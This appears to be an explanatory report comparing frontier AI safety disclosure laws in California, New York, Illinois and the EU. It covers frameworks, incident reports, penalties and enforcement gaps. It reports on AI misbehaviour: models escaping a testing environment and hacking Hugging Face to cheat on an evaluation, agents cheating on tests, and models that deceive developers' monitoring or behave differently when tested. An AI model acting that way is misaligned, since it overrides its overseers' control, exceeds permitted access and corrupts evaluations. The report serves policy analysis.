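# Enforceable safety disclosure requirements for frontier AI developers

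## What is a safety disclosure duty, and what makes one enforceable?

A safety disclosure duty is a legal obligation on a company to publish statements about the dangers of its products or file them with a public authority. Such duties are recent for the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. California enacted one in September 2025, in SB 53, and New York, Illinois and the European Union also have laws. The duties fall on frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above a legal computing threshold. The American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and place heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

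The state laws are about catastrophic risk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased answers or lost jobs.

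### What developers know and outsiders do not

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and the results belong to the company. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Outsiders know about these test results because the companies chose to disclose them.

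Outsiders know less about the safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models once in use. The scores are two years old and rely on what developers submitted, so they give only a rough picture of the starting point. Developers also need to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model. For several standard protections, including the detection of insider threats, outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers use them, according to the report.

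Disclosure duties can also cover incidents, which only the company may notice, and the company's internal use of unreleased models. A developer can use a model on its own systems before anyone outside the company knows it exists. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, treated internal use as a central concern because the most serious risks may appear well before release.

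Developers' own knowledge is limited too. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. A disclosure duty only passes on information the company already has, unless the law also requires the company to investigate.

### Why legislators chose disclosure

A legislature worried about these risks could require a licence before release, or write a technical standard that every model has to meet. Both require the state to say in advance what an acceptably safe model looks like, and in 2025 nobody could say that with much authority. Bommasani and colleagues describe methods for testing models as nascent and ad hoc. They also discuss what the first International AI Safety Report called the "evidence dilemma", in which legislators must choose between making early rules that may turn out useless and waiting for proof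 that may come too late. A disclosure duty lets a legislature act without first defining acceptable safety. Developers have to explain their own approach, which produces evidence for later rules. Complying also costs them fairly little, because they already produce much of the information for internal use. However, a developer can disclose everything the law requires and still release a dangerous model.

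California's legislature had first tried a much stronger measure, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

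Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He accepted the need for enforcement, writing that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". SB 53 became law exactly a year later, and it still selects companies by computing power, but now also by revenue. The two bills therefore differ mostly in what they require of the companies they cover. This difference may answer Newsom's objection better than it seems to, because a badly drawn threshold does less harm when it triggers only paperwork.

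Meanwhile, companies had been publishing without being required to. The Biden administration and the G7 had secured voluntary commitments to issue transparency reports, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, also emphasized publication. By Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, setting out their rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. But a company that publishes voluntarily can also disclose less, or stop. In the opening findings of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the legislature acknowledges that such frameworks had become an industry practice among major developers, but says that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public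 can monitor and enforce.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The reasoning behind the change of course comes largely from the California Report, published on 17 June 2025. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead the work at the time of the veto. The report's slogan is "trust but verify". It recommends relying on developers to describe their technology, since they understand it best, and giving independent people the means to check what they say. For this it proposes legally protected outside evaluators, safeguards for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events.

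Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed doubt. After they lobbied against anything stronger, the first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". ExxonMobil's researchers projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

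Two cases of concealment cannot show how common concealment is, and Bommasani and colleagues say that AI companies need not share the motives of tobacco or oil firms. Their claim that outside assessment could have changed the course of climate policy is conjecture. Legislators can still learn from these histories that what a company says can differ from what it knows for decades, and that outsiders may have no way to tell until a lawsuit opens the files. The cigarette packet is also a warning for anyone drafting a disclosure law, because smokers learned very little of what the companies knew even though the companies printed the line.

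Some scholars object that laws of this kind amount to "transparency washing", which means pursuing disclosure in place of real change. The report concedes that disclosure alone guarantees neither accountability nor redress. It argues that information should go to the public under clear standards, and that governments should decide beforehand how they will use it. Whether a law meets those conditions depends on how it is drafted.

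### The basic documents

Disclosure laws for frontier AI work through a small set of documents, and SB 53 contains all of them in a simple form.

The safety framework comes first and applies across the company's models. It sets out which abilities the developer tests for, what result would count as dangerous, what the developer will do in that case, and who inside the company decides. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report on that model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Many companies already publish something similar as a "system card" or "model card", and the statute lets them use it to meet this requirement. Readers can compare the two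 documents to see whether the company reports doing what it promised. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that once a developer names its danger thresholds, outside experts can also test the model against them.

The other two documents go to an authority, which in California is the Office of Emergency Services. A large frontier developer files a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, by default every three months. Any frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists the kinds of events that count, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

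### Telling the public and telling an authority

Publication lets many more people check what a developer discloses. Bommasani and colleagues prefer it as the general rule because government resources are thin and citizens, journalists and academics often spot technological harms first. It also lets customers compare developers, which could reward the careful ones. But full details of how a safeguard fails would help attackers, and full details of how a model works would help competitors, so developers tend to publish summaries and redacted documents.

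A confidential filing can include details that a public document leaves out, and it can reach people with the power to act quickly. Confidentiality may also encourage candour. American aviation, for example, has long had a confidential system for safety reports, which NASA administers. But a filing's usefulness depends on the office that reads it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the responsible federal agency billions of dollars over ten years. They also note evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and when reports are secret, outsiders can't easily tell that some are missing.

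SB 53 shows how much this choice can matter. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. By September, those assessments had become confidential summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis with the same title. The final statute exempts the summaries and incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, so readers will learn roughly what happened in the industry but not at which companies. If the office receives an alarming summary about internal use and does nothing, the public will probably never find out.

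### A checklist for enforceability

A statement binds a company only when the law has settled several separate questions about it. The table lists nine and applies them to "We test our models rigorously," an invented example of what any developer might put on its website today.

| Question | What the law has to settle | The invented sentence, with no law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must speak? | Which companies the duty covers, and whether a named person answers for the statement | "We" is nobody in particular, and nobody signs |
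| About what? | The subjects that the statement must cover | Unnamed tests of unnamed models for unnamed dangers |
| To whom? | The public, an authority, or both | Whoever visits the website |
| By when? | A date, or an event that starts the clock | No deadline; the company can delete the sentence tomorrow |
| In what form? | Free prose, set headings or prescribed wording | The company's choice |
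| To what standard of truth? | What counts as false or misleading, and what excuses a mistake | "Rigorously" has no agreed measure, so no test result contradicts it |
| Who can check? | Who may see the records behind the statement | Nobody outside the company |
| Who can sue? | Which official or private person may go to court | No disclosure law gives anyone a claim |
| What is the penalty? | A fine, a court order or some other consequence | None |

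Filling in some of the rows does not make up for leaving others blank. Suppose a statute required every large frontier developer to describe its testing on its website within 30 days or face a $1 million fine. A company could comply by publishing the same five words, and no prosecutor could prove them untrue. Anyone with the test records could, however, check a more specific statement, such as this invented one: "Before release we put 200 virology questions to the model; it answered 90 correctly, and our limit is 100." But if nobody outside the company ever sees the records, it could write 90 when the true figure was 130 and run little risk.

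The penalty's effect also depends on checking. If one false statement in ten is discovered, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, or 0.02% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. This excludes damage to reputation, which may well matter more but also occurs only if someone discovers the false statement.

Negotiations over SB 53 in the summer of 2025 were largely about the lower rows of the table. In July, the committee's amendments included yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. By September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audits had been removed, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the ban on false or misleading statements exempted those that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.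 The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls the result a pared-down successor to SB 1047. Only the state's Attorney General can bring an enforcement action, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model, so it had reason to state its criticism strongly, but the loss of the audits suggests that it was largely right.

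## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

New York and Illinois copied most of their laws from California's, often word for word, so the California text deserves the closest reading. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

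### The safety framework

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it conspicuously on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
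3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
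9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers

The list specifies the topics a developer must address but leaves nearly all the answers to the developer. The developer chooses its own thresholds under the second item, and the act does not limit how high they may be. A developer that almost never used outside assessors could probably comply with the fifth item by describing that as its approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in September 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

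The act sets a low minimum for what counts as a framework. It defines one as documented technical and organizational "protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, so a document that states good intentions but no procedures arguably does not qualify. Courts must also construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, which would help an Attorney General argue that a very thin document fell short.

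### A company's own rules become binding

SB 53's most distinctive feature is that it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which turns a private policy into a legal standard. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not release a model scoring above 60% on a test of virology skills until an outside laboratory has tried to defeat the safeguards. SB 53 does not itself prohibit releasing such a model, but releasing it without the outside test would violate the act, and the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million. Without SB 53, the commitment would be voluntary, and an official who wanted to act on a breach would have to rely on a general law, such as a ban on deceptive business practices.

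This lets a legislature enforce technical safety rules that it could not have written. Some of those rules may be stricter than anything it would have passed, since the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily before the law existed.

The drawback is that companies now have a reason to promise less, because each precise commitment adds another way to break the law, while a vague promise of "appropriate safeguards" is hard to violate. SB 53 does little to offset this because it sets no minimum for how specific a commitment must be.

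The total penalty a developer could face is also uncertain, because the $1 million cap applies to each violation and the act does not define a single violation. If a developer skips ten promised tests before one release, a court might count one violation or ten.

### Changing the framework, and redacting it

A developer can change the framework that binds it, and no authority has to approve the change. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act sets no standard for the justification.

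The 30 days appear to run from the date of the change. A developer could loosen a rule in its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and tell the public on 31 March. The Attorney General might reply that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one. That argument has some support, since the act requires the developer to publish the same framework that it complies with, but the text is not clear on this point.

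Still, the rule lets readers see when a company weakens its commitments, because they can compare the two versions and judge the reason given. A justification that misled them about how the company manages catastrophic risk could violate the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements.

Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full text for five years. Readers will therefore usually know that something is missing. But the developer decides what is necessary, the act does not provide for an official to review that decision beforehand, and the retained text is useful only if an investigator later obtains it.

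### The transparency report

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report must include seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns danger, so a company could complete the report without testing the model for anything.

Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the other steps they took under the framework, but the act does not define "summary". The California Legislature declares in its opening findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is required, but the operative sections prescribe no headings, units or form. They encourage developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

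A model needs a transparency report only when its developer "deploys" it, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model that stays inside the company therefore never needs a report, however capable it is. A modified model needs a new report only if the modification is substantial, and the developer's own framework explains how the developer decides that.

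### Summaries of internal use

A large frontier developer can replace the default three-month interval for its confidential summaries with "another reasonable schedule" by notifying California's Office of Emergency Services in writing. The office does not have to approve the change.

The duty is to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this requires no summary for a quarter in which the company made no assessment. A company that regularly skipped assessments might be violating its own framework, which must describe how it assesses such risks, but only if the framework committed it to a timetable.

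The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The act gives it no power to inspect a developer's records or to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
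- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

The developer must report a qualifying event to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and a separate 24-hour alert applies to imminent danger. The office's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

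These definitions cover few incidents in which no one has yet been hurt. Under the first heading, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft has led to an injury, although the theft might be the last chance to prevent the harm. Earlier drafts were broader, but the September 2025 amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

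In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. If such an event injures nobody and stays far below the threshold of catastrophe, the developer has to report it only if it fits the fourth heading. That depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI itself, whether OpenAI had designed the test to elicit such behaviour, and whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could argue either side of each question in good faith, so a law about models escaping control may not clearly require it to report an escape.

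SB 53 has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident in its chapter on employees, which includes a theft of weights that damages property even if nobody is hurt. The chapter protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore qualify for protection by handling a type of incident that the company itself need not report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

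California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting requirements, and a developer may then follow those instead of the state's. The California act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### Who can be penalized

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation.

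SB 53's penalty section applies only to "a large frontier developer". A company that trains a frontier model but has $400 million in revenue must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. New York and Illinois limit their main penalty clauses in the same way. California's employee protections, however, bind frontier developers of any size, and a court can order a company to stop retaliating and to pay a successful employee's legal fees. Other state laws might also apply to smaller developers, since SB 53 leaves those laws in place.

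It is hard to know how many companies fall into this gap at any time, but a fast-growing one easily can, because the revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028, even if it released a highly capable model before then.

### How the bill was narrowed

Late amendments to the bill removed the outside audits, lowered the maximum penalty and added the good-faith exception, among other changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says all of these changes were made "to address opposition concerns".

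Several of these changes reduced the number of companies and people the act covers. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the computing threshold. They also removed the whistleblower protections for contractors, which matters if a developer uses outside staff for safety work. The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass a law to adopt them.

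Other changes added exclusions to the act's definition of catastrophic risk. It does not cover risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The act also overrides newer local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city such as San Francisco cannot add its own.

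At the September hearing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Three more business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless it was amended. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had lobbied against it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

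Some of the narrowing was sensible. A share-price crash is a poor measure of catastrophe, and a model that repeats information already in library books adds little danger. But the cuts to penalties, audits and reportable incidents made violations of the act cheaper and harder to notice.

### What New York changed

New York's legislature first passed a much harsher bill. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A requirement for outside auditors had been removed before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

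Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace much of it. New York governors can negotiate such "chapter amendments" when they sign. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the weakening of the bill to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

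That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps California's definitions, ten subjects, false-statement clause and rules on amendment and redaction. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no substantive effect, or may modestly signal that developers should say more about their actual operations. The words "in detail" look more useful to a prosecutor, who could argue that a vague framework does not comply.

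New York is also much stricter about timing. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company that was still investigating could claim in California that it had not yet "discovered" anything, but in New York it would have to explain why the facts it already had did not support a reasonable belief.

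A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act. Large developers need the office's agreement to depart from the three-month interval for internal-use summaries. The office may also make rules, though it doesn't have to, including ones that require additional reports or publications, such as information after an incident or copies of frameworks. This power may turn out to be the biggest difference from California, because the office could demand more from developers without new legislation.

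From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, though the statement contains nothing about safety. It lists the developer's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former holders from the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material information changes.

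The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information remains uncorrected. A company that never registered would owe $365,000 a year on top of its unpaid share of the costs. The Attorney General might also be able to treat the missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

It is unclear whether registration has begun. The act lets the office decide how companies file, and the department does not appear to have published a form. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* described the office as "as-yet-unnamed". Once companies register, the office must publish a list of them, so New York, unlike California, will have an official public record of which companies count as large frontier developers.

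Penalties under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California's SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections of its own. It exempts universities' academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### What Illinois changed

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California had dropped the same requirement a year earlier to appease opponents, but OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

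The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines the employee protections from California's earlier law with the 72-hour incident-reporting deadline, scale of penalties and disclosure statement from New York's. Developers must report incidents to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and must renew the disclosure statement every year.

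Illinois requires registration from 1 January 2027 and a framework from 1 January 2028. The yearly audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The section on transparency reports has no start date, so it presumably applies as soon as the act takes effect. In that case, large developers will have to summarize assessments during 2027 that were made under a framework Illinois does not yet require. This should cause few problems, since California already requires companies of that size to have one.

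Illinois also took a small step towards a fixed format by requiring large developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, to "facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not specify which format to use, and machine-readable summaries can still be vague. Still, if companies used compatible formats, researchers could collect and compare the summaries far more quickly.

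| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General also receives incident reports |
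| Framework | Ten subjects | Same subjects, "in detail" | Same subjects |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
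| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Company registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Employee protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main civil penalty for smaller frontier developers | None | None | None |
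| First official report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

### Should developers keep control of the content?

All three states left the substance of the framework to the companies. Apart from the lack of agreed ways to measure safety, the best argument for this is that a developer can revise its thresholds as soon as a new danger appears, while California needs a new statute even to change the definition of a frontier model. A developer can also use one framework in several states. Hochul praised New York's law for creating "a unified benchmark" with California's, which would have been impossible if each state had required different tests.

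The freedom has a drawback for developers too. Gluck points out that neither the California nor the New York law explicitly requires particular tests, so a company cannot be sure how much testing is enough. Cautious developers may test more than they need to, while others may do little and wait to see whether anyone sues.

By August 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies regulated by SB 53, was arguing that the law required too little. In a LinkedIn post reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, it called on California to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The post came about a month after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face.

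SB 53 currently requires a developer to describe how it secures its unreleased weights and handles incidents, and then to do what it described. OpenAI's proposal would make the law also impose a specific safety practice, by requiring developers to monitor their models whether or not their frameworks mention monitoring. This would help companies notice incidents they would otherwise miss, which reporting deadlines cannot do. It would do little to help outsiders check what a company says about its results.

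Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a regulatory "moat", because OpenAI can absorb the costs more easily than newer competitors. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could afford compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway, and his warning is more credible because his own business might gain from compulsory monitoring. The size of OpenAI's advantage would depend on which companies the rules covered. If California kept the $500 million threshold, the smallest companies would be exempt, and the cost would fall mainly on rivals with substantial revenue.

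On 3 September 2026, five legislators from the three states who had sponsored the laws, including Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, published a statement prompted by reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that would slow the race for more capable models until work on safety had overtaken it, with third parties able to verify that everyone complied. It did not propose amendments to the laws. The legislators added that the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

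The people who wrote the disclosure laws turned to a voluntary agreement within a year of the first law's passage. The two approaches could work together. If a large developer wrote its pacing commitment into its safety framework, breaking it would already violate SB 53, and would also violate the New York and Illinois laws once their framework duties took effect. The developer could still amend the framework to remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and its justification within 30 days.

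## How does European Union law make disclosure binding?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to give most safety information to a regulator, whereas the American state laws make them publish much of it. The act imposes broad duties, leaves the details to a voluntary code, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and test models itself. The Commission's AI Office handles day-to-day supervision.

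### The articles and annexes

The relevant part of the act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A "provider" is a company that puts such a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The act also has no revenue test, so the heavier EU duties probably reach more companies than the American ones. The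 Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page in its online edition of the act, lists four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only the last duty requires disclosure to the public, and it concerns training data rather than the model's dangers.

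The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, another online copy of the text, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack

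Article 55 itself requires testing, whereas in California the duty to test is only as demanding as the developer's own framework. But the terms "state of the art" and "adequate" protection leave much open to dispute, and Article 55 does not require the provider to publish anything.

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities, and Annex XII lists them for companies building on the model. Both annexes are part of the act and bind providers just as its articles do. The Commission can amend them as technology develops.

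The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### What signing the Code changes

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to explain how a provider can meet these duties. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

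A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a "harmonised standard", a formal technical standard under EU law. Unlike following the Code, following such a standard would create a legal presumption that the provider complies. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

Breaking the Code is therefore not automatically illegal. To fine a signatory that skipped a promised evaluation, the Commission would still have to show that the signatory had breached the act, most likely Article 55. California's Attorney General would only need to show that the developer had not followed its own framework.

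Signing still has practical consequences. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and will give them "increased trust", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The Commission must also consider Code commitments when it sets a fine. A company that refuses to sign keeps more freedom over its methods, but it has to persuade the regulator that those methods are good enough.

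| Layer | What it settles | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 | The duties | Binding; a breach can bring a fine |
| Annexes XI and XII | Minimum contents of the documentation | Binding; the Commission can amend them |
| Code of Practice | A detailed way to meet the duties | Voluntary; signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance |
| Commission guidelines | How the Commission interprets the duties | Not binding on companies or courts, but they guide enforcement |
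| Template for the training summary | The form of the public summary | Binding, because Article 53 requires providers to use it |
| Template for incident reports | The form of a report to the AI Office | Article 55 does not mention it |

### From framework to model report

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) first requires a signatory to write a safety framework. The framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, when it will run extra evaluations, and who is responsible. It also sets out "risk tiers" (levels of danger defined by the company), the safeguards for each tier, and an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next one. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

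Signatories choose their own danger thresholds, as companies do in California, but they must also justify them. A signatory must usually match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A company whose thresholds were far looser than its competitors' would have trouble calling them state of the art. This comparison would help little, however, if every company loosened its thresholds together.

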